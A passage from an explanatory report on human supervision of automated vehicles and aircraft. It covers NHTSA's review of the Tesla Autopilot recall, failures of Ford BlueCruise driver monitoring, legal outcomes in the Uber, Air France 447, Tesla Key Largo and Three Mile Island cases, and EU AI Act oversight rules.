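| Drivers cancel Autosteer without realising | An optional setting in which pushing the steering wheel cancels the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably |
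| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls such as lights |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers stop supervising during the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced switch-offs, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Warnings are easy to overlook | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y |

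The first change addresses the mode confusion behind many of the crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane. But Tesla left this setting off by default in the recalled cars, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change it while driving. Drivers who do not know they are prone to mode confusion have little reason to look for the setting.

Almost 99 per cent of the cars (2,007,492) had received the update by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a visit to a garage could match that rate, but it doesn't measure whether the update worked.

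NHTSA soon had doubts about the recall's effect. *EA22002 Close Resume* records that on 25 April 2024 the agency closed its main Autopilot investigation because of the recall and opened a new one to find out whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in updated cars and disappointing results from the agency's own tests. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This suggests that the recall did little to tighten the steering-wheel check, the only check left when the camera cannot see the driver.

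NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars with the update. In nine, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path; in six, the car lost its grip on the road; and in five, the driver had apparently cancelled Autosteer by accident. All three kinds of crash had therefore continued. In the last year of its original review, NHTSA counted 216 such crashes, or about 18 a month, while the 20 later crashes occurred in just over four months. These figures do not show whether the crashes had become rarer, because the later count was preliminary and left out cars that had not yet received the update.

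A proper comparison needs the distance driven with and without the update. In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for these figures week by week, along with the number of hands-on-wheel warnings. It also asked why Tesla had released two related updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and the other in high-speed turning lanes. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, almost three years after the recall.

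NHTSA sometimes accepts software updates as sufficient. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) describes one such case, in which Tesla improved its cars' detection of obstacles and blocked cameras. Most of the Autopilot recall tried instead to change drivers' behavior, which is harder to verify than a change in what the car can do.

### Reminders that drivers learn to satisfy

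Drivers reliably respond to attention reminders, but it is less clear whether the reminders make them pay attention. Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, recorded people's everyday driving with a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), these drivers received a first warning for having their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. If the reminders had taught drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, the warnings should have become rare. Drivers seem instead to have made them part of their routine, letting go of the wheel until the car warned them.

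People can also respond to a reminder without changing much else, as the Williston driver did each time he touched the wheel. Reminders may even keep drivers' eyes on the road without making them act, as happened in Volvo's test-track experiments.

Suspending a driver's access to the automation, as Tesla does, gives drivers a stronger reason to obey warnings. But they can avoid suspension by responding quickly to each warning, which takes less effort than watching the road, so the penalty's effectiveness depends on how well the system checks their attention.

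Another approach is to leave the driver more to do. Some cars let the driver adjust the steering without switching the system off, and hold the centre of the lane less precisely. The NTSB cites research finding that this keeps drivers more engaged, partly because they can feel the system's imperfections. It also cites an IIHS finding that drivers did more unrelated things when using a newer system that steered for longer without a break than when using the same maker's earlier one. The NTSB considers such design a stronger remedy than warnings. However, it makes the feature less relaxing to use, which is a drawback for manufacturers, and it cannot work in a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

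Design also affects what people believe about the car. In an IIHS survey, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent across three makes. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more unrelated activities at the wheel.

### Two crashes in cars that watched the driver

Cameras were meant to correct the main weakness of the steering-wheel check, and the two BlueCruise crashes of 2024 tested them. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looked away from the road for five seconds, the car displayed a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still did not look up, the car added stronger warnings and finally braked to about 6 mph or to a stop. But a single 0.2-second look at the road restarted the five-second count.

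In San Antonio, the driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. His Ford hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph. The monitoring system recorded where he looked in the five seconds before the crash.

| Order | Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| 2 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 3 | Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| 4 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
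| 5 | Central screen | 1.0 second |
| 6 | Road | 0.2 seconds |

He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, yet the system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. None of his looks away came near the five-second limit. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds.

The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness, which was that the driver-monitoring system could record a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road. The driver, impaired by alcohol, was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The system recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds before impact, but a picture taken two seconds before impact showed her holding a rectangular object at about the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in an identical car and asked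 him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the road, whether he held the phone upright or sideways.

The automation was no better able to respond. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because signs and bridges could trigger false detections and needless braking. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect emergency braking of that generation to respond at night and at high speed, which left the driver as the only safeguard. In both crashes a car ahead had just swerved round the stationary vehicles, much as the lead car did in Volvo's experiments.

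Stricter monitoring already exists. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets tougher conditions for its top ratings.

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected after a total of 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
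| Phone at the top of the wheel | Recorded as looking at the road | Detected as phone use |

The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the 10-second total, so a system built to these rules should have caught him. It is less certain that another warning would have saved the man in the Honda. The driver had already received a warning 8 seconds before impact, when he was nearly 900 feet away, and soon looked at the screen again. Requiring a two-second look at the road might have helped more, by giving him longer to notice a stationary car. But the simulated car in the Munich study also counted drivers' looks away from the road over 30 seconds, and some of its drivers still hit the barrier or came very close.

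The NTSB recommended that Ford track the total time drivers spend glancing away from the road, detect whether they are looking at a phone or the road, and prevent them from switching off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on. It also objected that Ford's optional automatic speed limiter let drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the limit. It credited Ford with restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways, a limit that doesn't rely on drivers to follow it.

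The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard, although the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop one in 2020. The country also lacks the data to compare monitoring systems. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks after it happened, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum. One of the car's recording units saved no data about the crash. The NTSB now wants every new Level 2 car to record what its automation was doing and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.

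### Full automation or better supervision

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, thinks no monitoring technology will force people to pay attention. She told Fortune (2024) that a driver can face the road and still be "a million miles away". If she is right, it may be better to build cars that need no supervisor than to keep improving human supervision.

A simple calculation shows what this would require. Suppose that the automation meets *f* situations per million miles that it cannot handle, and that the supervisor misses a share *q* of them. The number of crashes per million miles is then

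*f* × *q*

Better automation lowers *f*, but it may also raise *q* by making the supervisor less attentive.

| | Situations it cannot handle (*f*) | Share missed (*q*) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early system, attentive supervisor | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Better system, inattentive supervisor | 1 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Better system, no supervisor | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate how even a poor supervisor can be worth keeping. Removing the supervisor in the second row would quadruple the crash rate unless the automation first became four times as reliable.

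The calculation leaves out two points in favour of full automation. Supervisors sometimes cause harm by intervening, as at Three Mile Island. Designers may also build a weaker system because they expect a person to compensate for it. Uber held back its car's braking partly to give the driver time to take over, and Ford's cruise control did not respond to stationary cars that the driver was supposed to see. A company that cannot count on a driver has to solve these problems itself or restrict where its cars can go.

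Both approaches therefore depend on how reliable the automation is in the conditions where people will use it. Newsday reported in March 2026 that Tesla was preparing to launch a car with no steering wheel or pedals while NHTSA was examining nine crashes in which the company's self-driving software had been slow to alert drivers in fog and other poor conditions. A faster alert would not help in a car without controls, so the software would have to detect when visibility was too poor to drive and stop safely by itself.

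## Who was held responsible

Courts and prosecutors treated the supervisors in these cases differently. Arizona convicted the test driver in Tempe and did not charge Uber. A French appeal court convicted the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer. A Florida jury split the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash between the driver and Tesla.

### Why a probable cause is not a verdict

The NTSB names a "probable cause" to help prevent future accidents. Under its rules, its investigations have no opposing parties and do not determine blame or liability. US law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they may use the facts its investigators collect.

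To hold someone responsible for an accident, a court has to find that they failed in a duty, not just that their actions helped cause it. A criminal court usually also needs proof of a state of mind such as negligence or recklessness. The NTSB listed Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk as a factor in the Tempe crash, but that did not mean it blamed her for her death.

### Tempe: a guilty plea and no trial

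The local prosecutors, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai county attorney reported "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert analyse what the driver could have seen, because her office thought the video probably misrepresented the events.

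Polk's decision not to charge Uber came more than eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company's poor safety culture. Prosecutors did not charge Uber after that either. The company had already settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported.

In 2020 Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. It does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported, and a court could reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. She also had to pay restitution, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023).

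Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, which made a crash "not a question of if but when". Because of her plea, no jury weighed this argument or decided whether she had been watching the television show or reading work messages.

Prosecutors have also charged an ordinary motorist. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. Newsday described the case as probably the first felony prosecution of someone using partial automation. The driver pleaded no contest and received probation.

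### Air France 447: from acquittal to conviction

The pilots died in the crash, and the criminal case concerned the two companies. The case changed direction several times, according to a summary by the Paris Court of Appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2019 | Investigating judges dismiss the case |
| 12 May 2021 | Appeal judges send Airbus and Air France to trial |
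| 17 April 2023 | The trial court acquits both |
| 27 April 2023 | Prosecutors appeal |
| 21 May 2026 | The Court of Appeal convicts both of involuntary manslaughter |

The trial court found that Airbus had committed "four acts of imprudence or negligence", including its failure to replace probes that seemed to freeze more often, according to Firstpost's *France*. But the court held that "no certain causal link" connected the companies' errors to the crash, as DW's *France* (2023) reported. The later conviction therefore depended largely on a different view of causation.

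The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists six faults, four by Airbus and two by Air France:

1. Airbus did not provide a cockpit message explaining the origin of the failure.
2. It did not introduce a new procedure for recovering from a stall before the accident.
3. It classified the loss of airspeed readings as "major" instead of "hazardous", so Europe's regulator did not order better training or ground the aircraft.
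4. It was slow to tell airlines about the danger.
5. Air France did not train its crews adequately for this situation.
6. It did not learn enough from the icing incidents that its own crews had reported in 2008 and 2009.

The court held that each fault had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way. It rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' mistakes were the only cause of the crash and had broken its link to the company's conduct. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the trial court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026).

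AFP also quoted the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Taken literally, this leaves the pilots with no responsibility. The published list of faults, however, rules out only that the pilots' mistakes were the sole cause.

The word "certain" is easier to defend for some faults than for others. Neither copilot had trained for this emergency at high altitude, and their responses reflected that lack of training. The effect of the missing message is harder to establish. The copilots recognised the loss of airspeed without it, and other crews kept control even though they generally did not follow the right procedure.

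The court fined Airbus and Air France €225,000 each, the maximum. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) equated the fine to a few minutes of either company's revenue. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son and heads a Brazilian victims' association, told Newsday (2026) that he wanted executives to go to prison. French law makes that difficult. Ordinary negligence that contributed indirectly to a death is enough to convict a company of manslaughter, but convicting an individual for an indirect contribution requires a more serious fault.

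Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, so the convictions are not final. That court reviews only points of law, but it could order another full trial. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' position at the first trial. The prosecutors had changed their position by the second trial and asked for the maximum fine.

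### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

McGee settled with the victims' side before the trial, according to *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*, so only Tesla was a defendant. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Tesla blamed McGee, who was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the cruise control. In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee.

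Reports of the award differ because Tesla owes only its share of the compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses. The amounts in the right-hand column come from Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Dividing the first two by 0.33, Tesla's share, gives the full losses.

| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
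| Angulo | About $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | About $329 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending and argues that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

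The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages make no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This objection is not decisive, because punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a company that caused a third of the harm can still have behaved very badly. The size of the punitive award is easier to challenge, since $200 million is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory amount. Based on Tesla's share, that limit would be about $128 million.

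Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the jury cleared the company in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. That defence may have been less persuasive in the Key Largo case because the victims were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot.

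Tesla has settled other cases, so no jury has divided the fault in them. In April 2024 it settled with the family of Walter Huang, the driver in the Mountain View crash. In September 2026 it reached a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck, killing the car's driver and severely injuring his brother. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), the judge had already called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraud claim to go ahead.

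### Three Mile Island: a conviction over earlier tests

Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran Three Mile Island, was convicted in a criminal case over leak tests done in the months before the accident, not over the accident itself. A federal grand jury charged it in 1983. Operators had to measure how much coolant was escaping and shut the reactor down if unexplained leakage exceeded one gallon a minute. Prosecutors alleged that staff had manipulated these tests and thrown away bad results.

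In February 1984 the company pleaded guilty to one charge and no contest to six others. It paid a $45,000 fine and gave $1 million for emergency planning around the plant. Prosecutors charged none of the four men on duty over the accident itself.

Metropolitan Edison's parent company had meanwhile sued Babcock & Wilcox, partly for failing to pass on the lesson of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. They settled in 1983 for about $37 million in discounts on the manufacturer's future services, so no court decided how to divide the blame among the operators, the utility and the manufacturer.

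### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, its human supervisor can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over it. She compared the supervisor to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the supervisor protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her main historical examples were Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

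She claims that the supervisor takes most of the blame and that the supervisor had little control. The outcomes support one of these claims more than the other.

| Case | Supervisor's control | Outcome for the supervisor | Outcome for the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Ample time, but a misleading light and poor training | No charges over the accident | Conviction for earlier leak tests |
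| Air France 447 | Full control, but confusing signals and poor training | No charges; all three pilots died | Manslaughter convictions, under appeal |
| Tempe | Working brakes and 2 to 4 seconds to respond, if attentive | Guilty plea and probation | No charges against Uber; civil settlement |
| Key Largo | Working brakes and steering | Civil settlement; 67 per cent of the fault | 33 per cent of the fault; $243 million in damages, under appeal |

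Tempe fits the first part best, because Vasquez was the only person convicted, although the NTSB had also criticised Uber and the state of Arizona. It fits the second part less well, because she could have watched the road, even though she had no control over the software or the decision to remove her colleague.

Air France 447 seemed to support the theory as a prediction about courts until the companies were convicted in May 2026, and the case now counts against it. After their acquittal in 2023, the companies had no criminal liability and continued to blame the pilots. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL, which took part in the case, welcomed the conviction and said that holding the pilots alone responsible was unacceptable.

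Court rulings only partly test Elish's argument, which was also about press coverage and public opinion. The experiment in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) gives her some support on the last point. Members of the public mainly blamed the driver, even when they recognised that automation had made the crash harder to avoid.

The type of legal case may explain much of the variation in who was held responsible. A Florida jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault, and French prosecutors can charge a company with manslaughter for ordinary negligence. In a criminal case against one driver, the court decides only whether that driver is guilty. The supervisor is therefore most at risk of being held responsible when prosecutors decline to charge the company, as they did in Arizona.

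### What a supervisor owes

The opposing view is that someone who agrees to supervise a dangerous machine has a duty to other people to pay attention. The prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge in Vasquez's case that "the defendant had one job and one job only," by which she meant watching the road. Uber paid Vasquez to do this, trained her and banned phone use at the wheel. Herzberg had no say in the test and depended on Vasquez.

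The argument for holding supervisors responsible is strong when they chose to do something else, such as starting a television show before a drive or reaching for a phone at 62 mph. It is weaker when they tried to do the job and failed, as the operators at Three Mile Island did, because it is unfair to punish people for failing at something very few could manage.

The supervisor and the company can both be responsible. A company that knows drivers' attention will lapse has a duty to plan for this, and the driver still has a duty not to make it worse. The Florida jury took this approach when it assigned most of the fault to McGee but still made Tesla pay.

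### Laws that require a human overseer

Lawmakers often respond to doubts about an automated system by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies for software that helps officials make decisions. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting the software's errors, and that the policies therefore give false reassurance. In his view, this reassurance helps to legitimise flawed systems and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the overseer.

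Green wanted to move the burden of proof to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system. Uber would have struggled to show that oversight worked in its test programme, because it had hardly checked whether a driver alone in the car kept watching the road.

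Green studied government decisions, such as those on bail and benefits, where an overseer usually has more than a few seconds to respond. His argument about evidence also applies to cars and aircraft, but the remedy he proposes, public approval, may not suit every product.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts much of the duty on designers. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

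- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

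These duties address part of Green's criticism, because naming a human overseer is not enough to meet them. A control panel that showed only the command sent to a valve would probably not meet the first duty. But Article 14 sets no measure of effective oversight, such as the share of faults that overseers must catch in a trial. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since a person can know about it and still miss a fault.

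The article does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take its standards into account when writing future rules under those laws.
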